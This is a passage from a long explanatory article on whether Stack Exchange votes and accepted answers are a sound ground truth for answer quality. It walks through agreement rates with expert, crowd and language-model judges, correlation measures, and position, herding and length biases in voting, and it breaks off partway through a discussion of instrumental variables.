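# Community votes as ground truth for answer quality: agreement, bias and statistical power

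## How votes and accepted answers arise, and what a ground truth must do

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer websites, each devoted to one subject, such as mathematics, cooking or the Ubuntu operating system. The oldest site, Stack Overflow, opened in 2008 and covers programming. Users post questions, other users write answers, and readers vote the answers up or down. The person who asked can also mark one answer as the solution. Many researchers who build automatic measures of answer quality test them against the votes or the asker's mark, which they treat as the correct ranking. This reference is called the ground truth, and when a measure disagrees with it, the researchers count the measure as wrong.

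Votes are attractive as ground truth because they are free, plentiful, and cast by people who care enough about the subject to visit a site about it. Stack Overflow alone holds over 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and its parent network publishes the data every quarter (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, 2026, *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*). Hiring experts to rank even a thousandth of those answers would be expensive.

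### Who votes, and what the page does with the votes

An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so an answer with 10 upvotes and no downvotes gets the same score as one with 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes. Sorting the answers to one question by score gives each a vote rank, with rank 1 for the highest score. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, a study of 250 Stack Exchange communities, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) report that the default page lists answers from highest to lowest score and puts tied answers in random order. This order affects later voting, because answers near the top attract more votes.

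For most of Stack Overflow's history, newcomers could not vote. Users earn reputation points when others upvote their posts or accept their answers, and the site required 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote. Downvoting an answer also takes one point from the voter. In autumn 2025, the company opened voting to all users through "free votes" (Stack Overflow, 2025). Users still below the thresholds get five of these a week, according to the Stack Overflow help page. Scores in the archive therefore come mostly from people who had already contributed something that others liked, while scores from 2026 can include votes from complete beginners.

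The archive is less useful for ranking answers than its size suggests. Burghardt and colleagues analysed data from 2009 to September 2014, containing 23 million votes. About 10% of questions had no answer and 42% had only one, so roughly half had too few answers to rank. On the technical sites, 22% of answers had no votes.

Anyone who uses Stack Overflow votes as ground truth today is mostly using old votes, because the site now receives few new questions. Programmers asked 207,000 questions in March 2014 and 1,304 in July 2026, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the company's public query tool. The mix of questions may have shifted too. In the company's 2026 survey of developers, 64% said they visit less often for simple questions, and developers also reported asking more advanced ones, according to a company post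 quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026).

### The accepted answer

Only the asker can accept an answer, and only one per question, so acceptance is one person's judgement, usually made early. Burghardt and colleagues report a median wait of about four and a half hours for the answer that the asker eventually accepted. Askers on technical sites accepted an answer to 59% of questions, so the rest lack this signal.

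Until September 2021, every site in the network pinned the accepted answer to the top of the page, whatever its score. Stack Overflow then dropped the pin on its own site and began sorting strictly by score, which users had requested since 2013. The company offered the change to the rest of the network, but some communities objected, so it kept the pin on sites that did not ask to remove it. Mathematics, Physics and Chemistry removed the pin, while Super User, Code Review and Puzzling kept it. A researcher who pools data from several sites has to check each site's setting and remember that all votes from before September 2021 come from pages with the pin.

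Commenters on that announcement disagreed about whether votes or acceptance deserves more trust. One user called the asker the person least qualified to know which answer should come first, and cited an experiment on Stack Overflow as proof. Another argued that the asker is the one with a reason to run the proposed solution, while people without the problem often upvote whatever looks convincing. A user from Worldbuilding, a site about inventing fictional worlds, pointed out that askers there cannot test an answer. All three observations can be true on different sites, so a result about acceptance on a programming site may not hold on a parenting site.

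The company itself has become less enthusiastic about acceptance. In an October 2025 post about a planned redesign, Stack Overflow wrote that it had heard the accepted answer "isn't always the best one" and proposed a less prominent badge. According to the timetable in Stack Overflow (2026), a trial version of the redesign went live in February 2026, with full launch due in April. *Stack Overflow abandons redesign beta after criticism* reports that the company dropped the redesign before the full launch, after heavy criticism from users. The 2021 rule therefore still governs the order of answers on Stack Overflow.

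One change from the same period did survive. On 19 February 2026 the company opened its experiment with open-ended questions to all users (Stack Overflow, 2026). These questions ask for opinions and recommendations, and their announced design replaces the usual votes with a thumbs up or down and removes acceptance. A test set built on scores and accepted answers should therefore exclude these questions.

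### How often the two signals agree

If votes and acceptance both identified the best answer, the accepted answer would always have the highest score. Sun, Vishnu and colleagues (2018) checked this in *ColdRoute*, a paper about sending new questions to suitable experts, using only questions with at least five answers on eight large Stack Exchange sites. The accepted answer had the highest score in about 70% of cases, was among the top two in about 85%, and was among the top three in about 95%.

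This is strong agreement compared with guessing. A random pick among five answers would have the top score 20% of the time and fall in the top three 60% of the time, and both figures drop with more answers. But votes and acceptance are not independent. When Sun and colleagues collected their data, every site still pinned the accepted answer to the top, and Burghardt and colleagues found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before. Some of the 70% probably comes from voters following the asker. The ColdRoute figures cannot show how much, because they compare final scores, not scores at the moment of acceptance.

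That leaves about three questions in ten where the crowd preferred another answer, even with the asker's choice pinned above it. For extreme cases, Stack Overflow awards the Populist badge to the author of a top-scoring answer with more than double the score of an accepted answer that itself scores above 10. In February 2026, 21 users earned it. The company says some of these answers take a different approach and others replace an outdated solution. An outdated solution may have been the right choice when the asker accepted it.

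Sun and colleagues concluded from their figures that finding the best answerer can be treated as predicting who will get the highest score. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it does not make acceptance or votes a measure of quality, since the asker and the crowd can both be persuaded by the same long, confident, wrong answer.

### Validity and reliability

A ranking by votes is valid to the extent that better answers tend to get higher scores. It is reliable to the extent that a second crowd of the same kind, voting separately on the same answers, would produce the same order. A ground truth needs both validity and reliability, and having one does not guarantee the other.

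In an invented example, a user asks how to remove repeated names from a Python list while keeping the remaining names in their original order, and receives four answers.

- Answer A passes the list through a dictionary, which drops the repeats and keeps the order in one short line.
- Answer B gets the same result with a loop and a record of the names already seen. It is correct but longer.
- Answer C also loops, but searches the whole output list for every name. It is correct, and slow on long lists.
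- Answer D turns the list into a set and back again. This removes the repeats but does not preserve the order, so it fails the question.

An expert would put them in the order A, B, C, D.

Now suppose 100 readers each upvote one answer, and most choose D because it is familiar and tidy. The scores are D 60, A 25, B 10, C 5. A second hundred readers give D 57, A 27, B 11, C 5. The two crowds agree on every pair of answers, so the ranking is perfectly reliable. But each crowd agrees with the expert on only three pairs (A over B, A over C, B over C) and disagrees on the three involving D. That is 50% agreement, the rate expected from guessing. Another thousand votes from similar readers would only make the wrong order look more certain. Judged against these votes, a quality measure that correctly put A first would score lower than one that shared the readers' preference for tidy code.

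In the opposite case, the readers are better judges but there are fewer of them. Suppose each reader upvotes one answer, choosing A with a probability of 28%, B with 26%, C with 24% and D with 22%. Averaged over many crowds, the scores fall in exactly the expert's order, so the voting has no systematic error. But if only five people vote, A outscores D in about 45% of crowds, D outscores A in about 31%, and the two tie in the rest. The process is valid in the long run, but the order on any one page is largely luck, and in this case more votes would help.

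Researchers can address unreliable votes by recruiting more voters or by using questions that already have many. If the votes are invalid, researchers need to correct whatever misleads the voters or use a different judge.

### Three correlation coefficients

Studies of votes usually report agreement as a correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Three coefficients are common, and they can give quite different values for the same data. Suppose a third crowd votes on the Python question, and an expert who cannot see the votes gives each answer a mark from 1 to 4.

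| Answer | Expert's mark | Score | Rank by mark | Vote rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Pearson's coefficient, r, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. It works on distances from the average. The average mark is 2.5, so the marks deviate from it by 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The average score is 14, so the scores deviate by −6, 26, −8 and −12. Multiply the two deviations for each answer and add up:

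(1.5 × −6) + (0.5 × 26) + (−0.5 × −8) + (−1.5 × −12) = −9 + 13 + 4 + 18 = 26

Then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. These sums are 5 for the marks and 36 + 676 + 64 + 144 = 920 for the scores:

r = 26 / √(5 × 920) = 26 / 67.8 = 0.38

Spearman's coefficient, ρ, is Pearson's formula applied to the ranks instead of the raw numbers. Without ties it reduces to a shortcut, in which d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers. Only A and B have a difference, of one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2:

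ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.80

Kendall's coefficient, τ, counts pairs. Four answers make six pairs. The expert and the crowd order five of them the same way and disagree about one, A against B:

τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

The gap between 0.38 and 0.80 comes from a single popular answer. If B had scored 10 instead of 40, every answer would have kept its rank, so Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients would have stayed the same, but Pearson's would have risen to 0.83. Vote counts often contain such outliers, so a Pearson correlation on raw scores can depend as much on one answer's popularity as on whether the crowd got the order right. Some researchers take logarithms of the scores first to shrink the outliers. The rank-based coefficients have the opposite weakness, because they treat a lead of one vote the same as a lead of a thousand.

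The expert and the crowd agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%. When there are no ties, Kendall's τ is twice the agreement rate minus one, so an agreement rate of 75% corresponds to a τ of 0.5. Ties are common among answers with few votes, and they require adjusted versions of both rank formulas.

A high Spearman coefficient on one question is weak evidence that a measure ranks answers as voters do. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders give a coefficient of 0.80 or more, so a random order would score this well one time in six. For this reason, test sets such as HumanRankEval, which checks whether a language model orders answers as voters did, combine results from many questions.

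Correlation also links reliability to validity. Suppose two crowds of equal size vote independently on a large set of answers, and their scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.49. A standard result in test theory implies that neither crowd's scores can be expected to correlate with quality above 0.7, the square root of 0.49. A researcher can calculate this upper limit before any expert reads the answers. However, a high correlation between crowds does not guarantee a high correlation with quality. The two crowds that preferred the broken answer D, for example, had almost identical scores.

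## Comparing votes and accepted answers with independent judges

Testing whether votes track quality requires independent judges, either experts or paid annotators, who compare answers without seeing the votes, who wrote them, or which one the asker accepted. When choosing between two answers, these judges pick the accepted or more upvoted one a little under two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. How good that agreement is depends on which questions the researchers picked and how often the judges were wrong.

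### Setting up the comparison

In the simplest design, a judge reads one question and two of its answers and says which answer is better. Both answers have to come from the same question because a popular question brings more votes to all its answers. The researcher also randomizes which answer appears first, since judges, like voters, can favour an answer because of its position on the page.

The agreement rate depends heavily on which pairs of answers are compared. Anyone can tell a careful solution from a one-line joke, so a test full of such pairs produces a higher rate than a test that compares competent answers.

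One judge per pair is too few. When a lone judge disagrees with the votes, either side could be wrong, and the data offer no way to tell. With two or more judges, the researcher can also measure how often they agree with each other. Most studies report this as a coefficient that corrects for chance, such as Fleiss' κ or Krippendorff's α. The two differ in detail but share a basic form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

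If judges pick each of two answers about equally often, they would agree on about 50% of pairs by chance. Judges who agree on 80% of pairs therefore have a chance-corrected agreement of (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Accepted answers on Stack Overflow

Amendola and colleagues made this comparison while studying whether askers on Stack Overflow favour answers by men. They started with questions posted since 2017 that had answers from at least one man and one woman, and inferred gender from user names. For the human check, they chose 220 questions with exactly two answers and gave them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They selected workers who had jobs in information technology and a record of reliable work.

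Ten workers judged each question from the text alone. Each picked the better answer, and the pick earned two, one or no points depending on how confident the worker was. The answer with more points became the panel's choice. Of the 220 questions, 22 were attention checks, and the researchers dropped every worker who failed one or who always picked the same answer. The panel chose the accepted answer on 66% of the 184 questions that remained after these exclusions. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a sample of this size, runs from about 59% to 73%.

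The workers often disagreed with each other. Their α was 0.30, which corresponds to two workers picking the same answer about 65% of the time. Amendola and colleagues conclude that choosing a best answer is inherently ambiguous. Ambiguity probably explains some of the disagreement, but some workers may also have been unable to tell which answer was right, because they might never have used the tools being discussed.

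The way the researchers filtered the questions also affects the 66%, and not always in the same direction.

- **Posting time.** They kept only answers that appeared no later than the accepted one, assuming that askers accept an answer as soon as it arrives. With two answers, the accepted one is therefore always the later. On that assumption the asker had seen one answer and held out for another, whose author could read the first and improve on it. This probably makes the accepted answer easier to recognise as better than on an ordinary page.
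- **Length.** They limited questions and answers to 1,000 characters. In the larger dataset behind the sample, accepted answers averaged 1,160 characters and the others 754. The limit thus removed many thorough answers that a judge might have recognised easily, which probably lowered agreement.
- **Attention checks.** They used questions on which the asker and all five of the study's language models agreed. This catches careless workers, but it also removes workers whose honest judgement differs from the asker's, which would raise agreement.

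Requiring a male and a female answerer left only 0.58% of the period's questions, and these were more popular than average. The researchers shuffled the answers for the language models but do not mention doing so for the workers. If the workers saw the answers in order of posting, any preference for the first or second would have changed the agreement rate, because the accepted answer always came second.

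The published numbers are not enough to calculate the combined size of these effects. The 66% figure is a fair estimate for short questions where the asker waited for a second answer, but only a rough one for other questions on the site.

### Upvoted answers on Reddit

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared votes with the choices of better-qualified judges. It used questions from the second half of 2021 on Reddit, a discussion site whose users vote posts up and down. Most came from a forum for simple explanations and the rest from one for history. The judges were 13 freelancers with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field, selected from 35 candidates after a paid trial. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph to justify every choice.

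In one part of the study, judges compared a highly upvoted answer with another human-written answer that had fewer upvotes. They preferred the more upvoted answer 62.4% of the time, averaged over seven fields.

| Field | Experts | Pairs | Preferred the more upvoted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 5 | 80% |
| Biology | 3 | 10 | 76.7% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 70% |
| Economics | 2 | 10 | 60% |
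| Law | 1 | 10 | 60% |
| Physics | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| Computing | 1 | 10 | 40% |

That makes 65 pairs in all. Treating each pair as one judgement, the 95% confidence interval is

0.624 ± 1.96 × √(0.624 × 0.376 / 65) = 0.624 ± 0.118

or roughly 51% to 74%. If each pair counts equally, instead of each field, the average drops to 61% and the interval runs from 49% to 73%, which includes guessing. The true intervals are somewhat narrower, because several experts judged some of the pairs. Still, this is thin evidence that upvotes track expert opinion at all, and the pairs should have been fairly easy, since one answer in each was highly upvoted.

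Chance would produce about as much spread as the table shows even if votes were equally good in every field, so the table is weak evidence that votes work in history and fail in computing. With ten pairs, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and the seven percentages in the table have a standard deviation of 14. The computing figure is four pairs out of ten, according to one person, and the history figure is based on five questions.

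In fields with more than one expert, two experts chose the same answer about 80% of the time, with κ ranging from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. These figures include comparisons with machine-written answers, on which the experts agreed less. A second expert therefore predicted the first one's choice considerably better than the upvotes did.

Some of the experts' disagreements were about what an answer is for. One answer to a question about how a loudspeaker can produce many frequencies at once compared sound to colliding ocean waves. A physicist rejected it because ocean waves and sound waves are different types of wave. Another physicist preferred it because the comparison made the idea easy to grasp. Xu and colleagues argue that neither expert failed at the task, and in a case like this there may be no correct ranking for the votes to match.

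The type of judge matters as well. Xu and colleagues compared 50 justifications from their experts with 50 from crowd workers in an earlier OpenAI project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Experts also treated completeness as decisive twice as often, while crowd workers cared more about brevity and specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. The comparison is loose because the two groups judged different questions, but experts and crowd workers could plausibly rank the same answers differently.

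The experts also compared highly upvoted human answers with answers by text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Averaged over fields, they preferred the model's answer 61.8% of the time. History was the main exception, at 24%. Because history supplied 45 of the 145 individual judgements, pooling them all lowers the preference for the model to 54%. When both answers were human, the same pooling gives a 64% preference for the more upvoted one. Language models have improved so much since 2022 that the 61.8% has little bearing on current ones. But it does show that the top-voted answer is at most the best on its page, and that a better one may be easy to write.

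### What assessors made of Yahoo's best answers

Judges can also grade each answer separately instead of comparing pairs, which shows how often a question has several good answers. The largest such exercise covered here comes from NTCIR, a Japanese series of workshops for testing search technology. NTCIR reports that its collection holds 1,500 questions and 7,443 answers from Yahoo! Chiebukuro, the Japanese version of Yahoo! Answers. The asker chose one "best answer" to each question, but NTCIR (2010) warned participants that this was the asker's favourite and "may not necessarily be of the highest quality". The organisers therefore hired four assessors to grade every answer, and combined the grades into four levels.

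*Microsoft Research Asia with Redmond at the NTCIR-8 Community QA Pilot Task* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2010) reports that an average question had 1.87 answers at the top level and 1.94 at the next. Questions therefore often have no single best answer, and if the asker's choice is the ground truth, a quality measure that picks another excellent answer is counted as wrong.

Askers chose a top-level answer on 73% of the questions that had one. The Microsoft team's best system managed 81%. The team also reported a finer measure, the value of the chosen answer's grade as a fraction of the best grade available on that question:

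| Way of choosing | Fraction of the best available grade |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.775 |
| Earliest answer | 0.821 |
| Asker's choice | 0.890 |
| Longest answer | 0.917 |
| Microsoft's best system | 0.921 |

Askers' choices scored about halfway between a random choice and a perfect one. Always picking the longest answer did better. The grades do not show whether longer answers were more informative or the assessors rewarded length for its own sake.

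Evaluating against the asker's choice can favor a system that assessors rate lower. The training data for one of the Microsoft team's other entries included the test questions and their best answers. That entry reproduced the asker's choice 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the team's best system. On the assessors' grades, however, it scored 0.886, behind both the best system and the longest-answer rule. Song and colleagues took this as a sign that fitting a system closely to askers' choices teaches it their personal preferences.

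Outsiders also find it hard to identify the answer an asker chose as best. Ishikawa, Kuriyama and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of Best-Answer Estimation for a Q&A Site*, had two assessors try to pick the best answers to Yahoo! Chiebukuro questions about love, computers, general knowledge and politics. They were right 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the assessor and the subject, compared with 34% to 38% for random guessing. They were least accurate on love advice and most accurate on computers.

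Askers seem to value much the same things as independent judges. In *Quantifying Human-Perceived Answer Utility in Non-factoid Question Answering* (Cambazoglu, Baranova and colleagues, 2021), 12 people each supplied 28 questions and rated the answers they received. The answers they found useful tended to be relevant, correct, complete and comprehensive. How important the question was to the asker made little difference. The gap between askers and assessors may therefore come less from taste than from how much each knows about the subject.

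For mathematics, the natural place to look is ARQMath, a series of search competitions built on Math Stack Exchange, but it does not provide a ready-made rate of agreement between votes and assessors' grades. Assessors graded answers to older questions as responses to new ones, of which there were 77 in the first year (Zanibbi, Oard and colleagues, 2020, *Overview of ARQMath 2020*). An excellent answer to an older question can therefore have a high vote score and still deserve a low grade for the new question.

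The 2022 edition could support a better test. *Overview of ARQMath-3 (2022)*, by Mansouri, Novotný and colleagues, reports that every new question had at least one known duplicate in the archive. The organisers collected the answers to those duplicates, sorted them by score, and sent up to 45 per question to the assessors. A researcher could group the assessors' grades by original page and check how often the higher-scoring answer got the higher grade.

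### Language models as judges

Amendola and colleagues used language models instead of people as judges for the tens of thousands of questions in their full dataset. They first tested five small models, all from 2024 or earlier, against the human panel. Agreement ranged from 54% for MonoT5, an older model for ranking search results, to 76% for Meta's LLaMA-3-8B.

LLaMA's 76% agreement with the panel isn't directly comparable to the askers' 66%, because the two figures cover different questions. The researchers ran each model three times with the answers shuffled and kept a question only if the model chose the same answer every time. For LLaMA, that left 104 of the 184 questions. The excluded questions were presumably the close calls, and the askers' 66% includes them. A fair comparison would score the askers on the same 104 questions. LLaMA's confidence interval of about 68% to 84% also overlaps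 with the askers' interval.

On the full dataset, the five models agreed with the accepted answer on between 49% (MonoT5) and 68% (LLaMA) of questions. The average question had about 2.2 answers, so guessing would give between 46% and 50%, and MonoT5 did no better than that. Adding answers posted within a day after the accepted one changed the range to 48% to 64%. The extra answers made a correct guess less likely, and the asker may have accepted an answer before some of them appeared.

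In *How Close Is ChatGPT to Developer Judgment?*, Reis, Maia and Dantas tested a larger and newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025), on 776 Stack Overflow questions about Java. They used only questions whose accepted answer also had the highest score, and had the model choose between that answer and four others from the same page. GPT-4.1 picked the accepted answer only 56% of the time, though guessing would give 20%.

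This figure is not directly comparable with the 66% for pairs. A model that picks the accepted answer out of five ranks it above the other four. If the model picks a different answer, it ranks that one above the accepted answer, but we don't know how it would rank the accepted answer against the remaining three. GPT-4.1's pairwise agreement therefore lies somewhere between 56% and 89%.

Two of the researchers then rated the 343 answers that GPT-4.1 had preferred to the accepted one, and found that 235 solved the problem fully or with only a few adjustments. Those 235 cases make up 30% of all the questions in the study, even though the asker and the voters agreed on the best answer in every case. The raters knew that the users had preferred another answer, and they did not grade the accepted answers in the same way. Their result shows that good alternatives are common, but not whether they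 were better than the accepted answers.

In 107 of the 343 cases, the answer GPT-4.1 chose had not yet been posted on the day the asker accepted one. Reis and colleagues found the acceptance dates in the public archive. Researchers can use these dates to remove answers the asker could not have seen, instead of assuming instant acceptance as Amendola and colleagues did.

Another reason to be careful with LLM judges on public data is that they may have seen it in training. In an early version of the test, Reis and colleagues labelled each answer with its real Stack Overflow number. For 96 questions, GPT-4.1 replied with the number of an answer that was not among the five options but did exist on the same page, so it had evidently learned parts of these pages in training. Such a model may also have learned which answers were popular, in which case it is not an independent judge.

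### Allowing for the judges' own mistakes

All these agreement rates understate the quality of the votes if the judges sometimes err. Suppose that votes put a pair in the right order with probability v and a judge does so with probability j, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = vj + (1 − v)(1 − j)

Solving for v gives

v = (agreement + j − 1) / (2j − 1)

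The same formula works for accepted answers, with v as the probability that the asker chose the better answer. With 66% agreement and judges who are right 80% of the time, v is 0.46 / 0.60, or about 77%.

| Judges right (j) | Askers right, from the 66% of Amendola and colleagues | Votes right, from the 62.4% of Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66% | 62% |
| 90% | 70% | 66% |
| 80% | 77% | 71% |
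| 70% | 90% | 81% |

So the estimate depends heavily on j, which nobody observes but which can be roughly inferred from how often the judges agree with each other. Two equally good judges with independent errors agree with probability j² + (1 − j)². Under those assumptions, the Reddit experts' 80% agreement implies that each was right about 89% of the time and that the upvotes were right about 66% of the time. Carrying the uncertainty from 65 pairs through the formula gives a range for the upvotes of about 51% to 81%.

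On Stack Overflow, the workers' 65% implies that a single worker was right about 77% of the time. The panel had up to ten workers. If their errors were independent, a majority of ten would be right about 97% of the time, so the correction would be very small and askers would be right on 67% of questions. If all ten tended to choose the same plausible but wrong answer, the panel was hardly better than one worker, and askers were right on about 79%. The true figure is probably between the two, and sampling error widens the range by several points at each end.

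A third source lets us calculate j instead of assuming it. For any two sources with independent errors, (2 × agreement − 1) equals the product of their values of (2 × accuracy − 1). In Amendola and colleagues' results, this product is 0.32 for askers and panel, 0.52 for LLaMA and panel, and 0.36 for LLaMA and askers. Solving the three equations gives accuracies of 84% for the panel, 74% for the askers and 88% for LLaMA. These estimates are rough because the three agreement rates come from different sets of questions and LLaMA's errors may not be independent of the askers'.

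That independence is the weak point of every calculation here. If votes and judges tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than the formula allows, and v comes out too high. In general,

agreement = vj + (1 − v)(1 − j) + 2c

where c is the covariance between being right on one side and being right on the other. Take judges who are right 80% of the time and askers who are right 70% of the time. Independent errors would give 62% agreement. A correlation of only 0.11 between their errors makes c equal to 0.02 and lifts agreement to 66%, the observed figure. A researcher who ignored the correlation would credit the askers with 77%.

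Length may be a shared source of error. The accepted answer was the longest on 63% of the questions in Amendola and colleagues' main dataset. In the Reddit study, experts preferred the longer answer 68% of the time, counting both pairs of human answers and pairs with a machine-written answer. If askers, voters and judges all overrate long answers, part of their agreement comes from that shared bias.

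## Measuring and correcting the biases in votes

Unlike an independent judge, a voter on Stack Exchange sees the answers ranked, with a score beside each one and the author's reputation and badges below it. An answer can therefore receive votes that its text alone would not have earned. Researchers have closely studied four influences on votes: the answer's position on the page, the votes it already has, its author's reputation, and how early it appeared.

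### How each bias changes a score

Position bias works largely through attention. Some readers stop after the first or second answer, so they never vote on the fifth, however good it is. Vote counts by position mix this bias with quality, because better answers also tend to rise. The cleanest way to measure the bias is to shuffle the answers for each reader. Each answer then appears at the top about equally often, so any extra votes at the top are due to position rather than quality.

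Herding occurs when the votes already cast influence later ones. A reader who sees a score of 40 may take the answer's quality for granted, or hesitate to downvote it. An experimenter can attach random scores to answers and check whether higher scores lead to more votes. With archived votes, a researcher has to find answers that gained early votes for some reason other than quality, such as a lack of competition.

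Readers may upvote an answer because of its author's reputation when they would ignore the same answer from a newcomer. But experienced users probably write better answers, so simply comparing their scores with those of newcomers overstates the bias. To separate the effect of reputation from that of answer quality, researchers need a source of reputation that is unrelated to skill.

An answer posted early has more time to collect votes and, for a while, no rivals. When a better answer arrives the next day, the early one already has the top position and a visible lead. Much of the advantage of posting early therefore comes through position and herding. If a regression includes posting order alongside list position and current score, the coefficient for posting order captures only the remaining advantage. Comparing only answers posted close together removes part of the head start.

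### List position and length in 250 communities

In their study of 250 communities, Burghardt and colleagues reconstructed the page as it was just before each vote. They recorded each answer's position, score, age, length, readability and number of links, along with its author's reputation and time on the site. They then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event from several factors at once, to find which attributes made a voter more likely to choose an answer. They scaled the attributes from 0 to 1 so the coefficients could be compared, and ran the analysis separately for each number of available answers, from 2 to 20.

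The two strongest predictors were an answer's position on the page and its share of all the words in the answers to that question. This share roughly measures how much of the screen the answer fills. The author's reputation, the number of links and the readability of the text mattered little.

Voters favoured answers that were long compared with their neighbours, but the coefficient for an answer's total number of words was slightly negative. Voters may have noticed larger blocks of text more, or they may have preferred answers that covered more than their rivals. The regression results are consistent with both explanations.

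As the number of answers grew, votes depended more on an answer's position and share of words, and the model predicted votes better. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that readers faced with many answers rely on simple cues instead of evaluating each one. Another possibility is that people who vote late, when there are more answers, are less careful. The researchers argue against a third explanation, that later answers improve on earlier ones and draw the votes, because posting order had little influence on votes, and even less as answers accumulated.

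Quality could still account for some of the pattern. A question with 15 answers has usually attracted many votes, so its page order may be a better guide to quality than the order on a page with two answers and three votes. In that case, even voters who read every answer carefully would agree with the page order more often on long pages. Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully tell from their data whether voters are using cues or recognizing quality.

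Their evidence on acceptance is stronger, because they compared votes for an answer before and after the asker accepted it. Voters already favoured the answer before acceptance, which suggests that they and the asker responded to some of the same features. They favoured it more afterwards, and this increase grew with the number of answers. Since the text had not improved, the increase must have another cause. Voters may have taken the asker's mark as a recommendation, or noticed the answer because the site had pinned it to the top. The later voters may also have been a different kind of reader.

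Askers relied on an answer's position and share of words even more than voters did, and the model predicted their choices more accurately. Burghardt and colleagues think this is because voters needed some reputation on the site, while askers could be complete beginners. They conclude that votes may be a better standard of quality than acceptance, although both depend on the layout of the page.

### Experiments with shuffled answers

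In a 2018 experiment reported in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman shuffled answers so that quality could not explain the effects of position or score. They copied questions from a Stack Exchange site for English learners and paid Mechanical Turk workers to choose the most correct of two or eight answers to each. One group saw no scores. The other saw invented scores, sorted from highest to lowest, and was told that these showed how many people had previously chosen each answer.

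In a second experiment, reported in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues, 2020), workers estimated quantities that could be checked objectively, such as the number of dots in a picture. Nearly 1,200 workers chose between two suggested answers shown in random order. For half of them, a label described the first answer as the most popular.

Without any bias, workers would choose from the top half of the list 50% of the time.

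| Experiment | Answers shown | Popularity information | Choices from the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | Invented scores | 58% |
| 2018 | 8 | Invented scores | 68% |
| 2020 | 2 | None | 52% |
| 2020 | 2 | First answer labelled most popular | 59% |

The 2018 group that saw no scores behaved less predictably. Its members preferred the first few answers when shown eight, but the last answer when shown two. The researchers have no explanation for this reversal. The direction of position bias may therefore depend on the length of the list and on what readers believe about its order.

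Once the researchers accounted for position, the size of the invented scores made no detectable difference to how well an answer did. Workers seem to have responded to the idea that the list was sorted by popularity rather than to the scores. The 2020 label may work the same way. Because it always appeared on the first answer, the increase from 52% to 59% combines the effects of popularity and position.

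Attention explains part of workers' preference for the answers at the top. In 2018, researchers tracked how long each worker's mouse rested on each answer, as a rough substitute for eye tracking. Workers spent more time on the higher answers, but when there were eight answers, they chose the top ones more often than the extra time would predict.

Burghardt and colleagues also compared the 2018 results with about 830,000 real votes on non-technical Stack Exchange sites, all cast before the asker accepted an answer. In both cases, votes declined similarly from the top of the page to the bottom. The higher answers were presumably better on the real pages but not in the experiment, so position alone could produce much of the pattern in real votes. The match is only approximate, and paid workers with no interest in the answers may rely on position more than people who need a solution.

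Even a modest bias can produce a large difference in scores. Suppose 100 readers each upvote one of two equally good answers, and each has a 59% chance of choosing the one at the top. The expected result is 59 to 41, a lead of 18 votes. With no bias, the difference between the two scores would average zero, with a standard deviation of 10. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

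For the 2020 experiment, Burghardt and colleagues built a mathematical model of how people choose. In the model, each person has a rough private guess and usually picks the suggested answer closest to it, but sometimes picks the first answer or chooses at random. They then simulated a site that always puts the more popular answer first. The better answer always ended up on top when the difference in quality was large, but an early lead could keep the worse answer there indefinitely when the difference was small. Vote ranks are therefore least reliable for answers of similar quality, even after many votes.

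The researchers also designed a ranking method that uses the model to infer quality from people's choices and the order in which they saw the answers. In simulations with two answers, it did at least as well as sorting by popularity or by the most recent choice. The method requires the order shown to each voter, which a site can record but an outside researcher has to reconstruct.

### Separating early votes from quality

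Researchers can't shuffle the answers on an archived page after people have voted, so Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, used instrumental variables, a method from economics. They applied it to about 1.9 million answers from three Stack Exchange sites: English, Mathematics and Super User (a site about computers).

The method addresses a problem with ordinary regression. Suppose that good answers on a hypothetical site average 4 early votes and 12 later ones, while weak answers average 2 and 6. An ordinary regression would estimate three extra later votes for every early vote. But the early votes may have had no influence, because good answers attract more votes at every stage. Adding quality to the regression would solve the problem, but nobody has measured quality.

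An instrument is something that changes the suspected cause and has no other connection to the outcome. For example, economists wanted to know how much college raises earnings, but able people are more likely to attend and would earn more anyway. The economists therefore used the distance between a person's home and the nearest college as an instrument, reasoning that living close makes attendance more likely but does not raise pay by itself.

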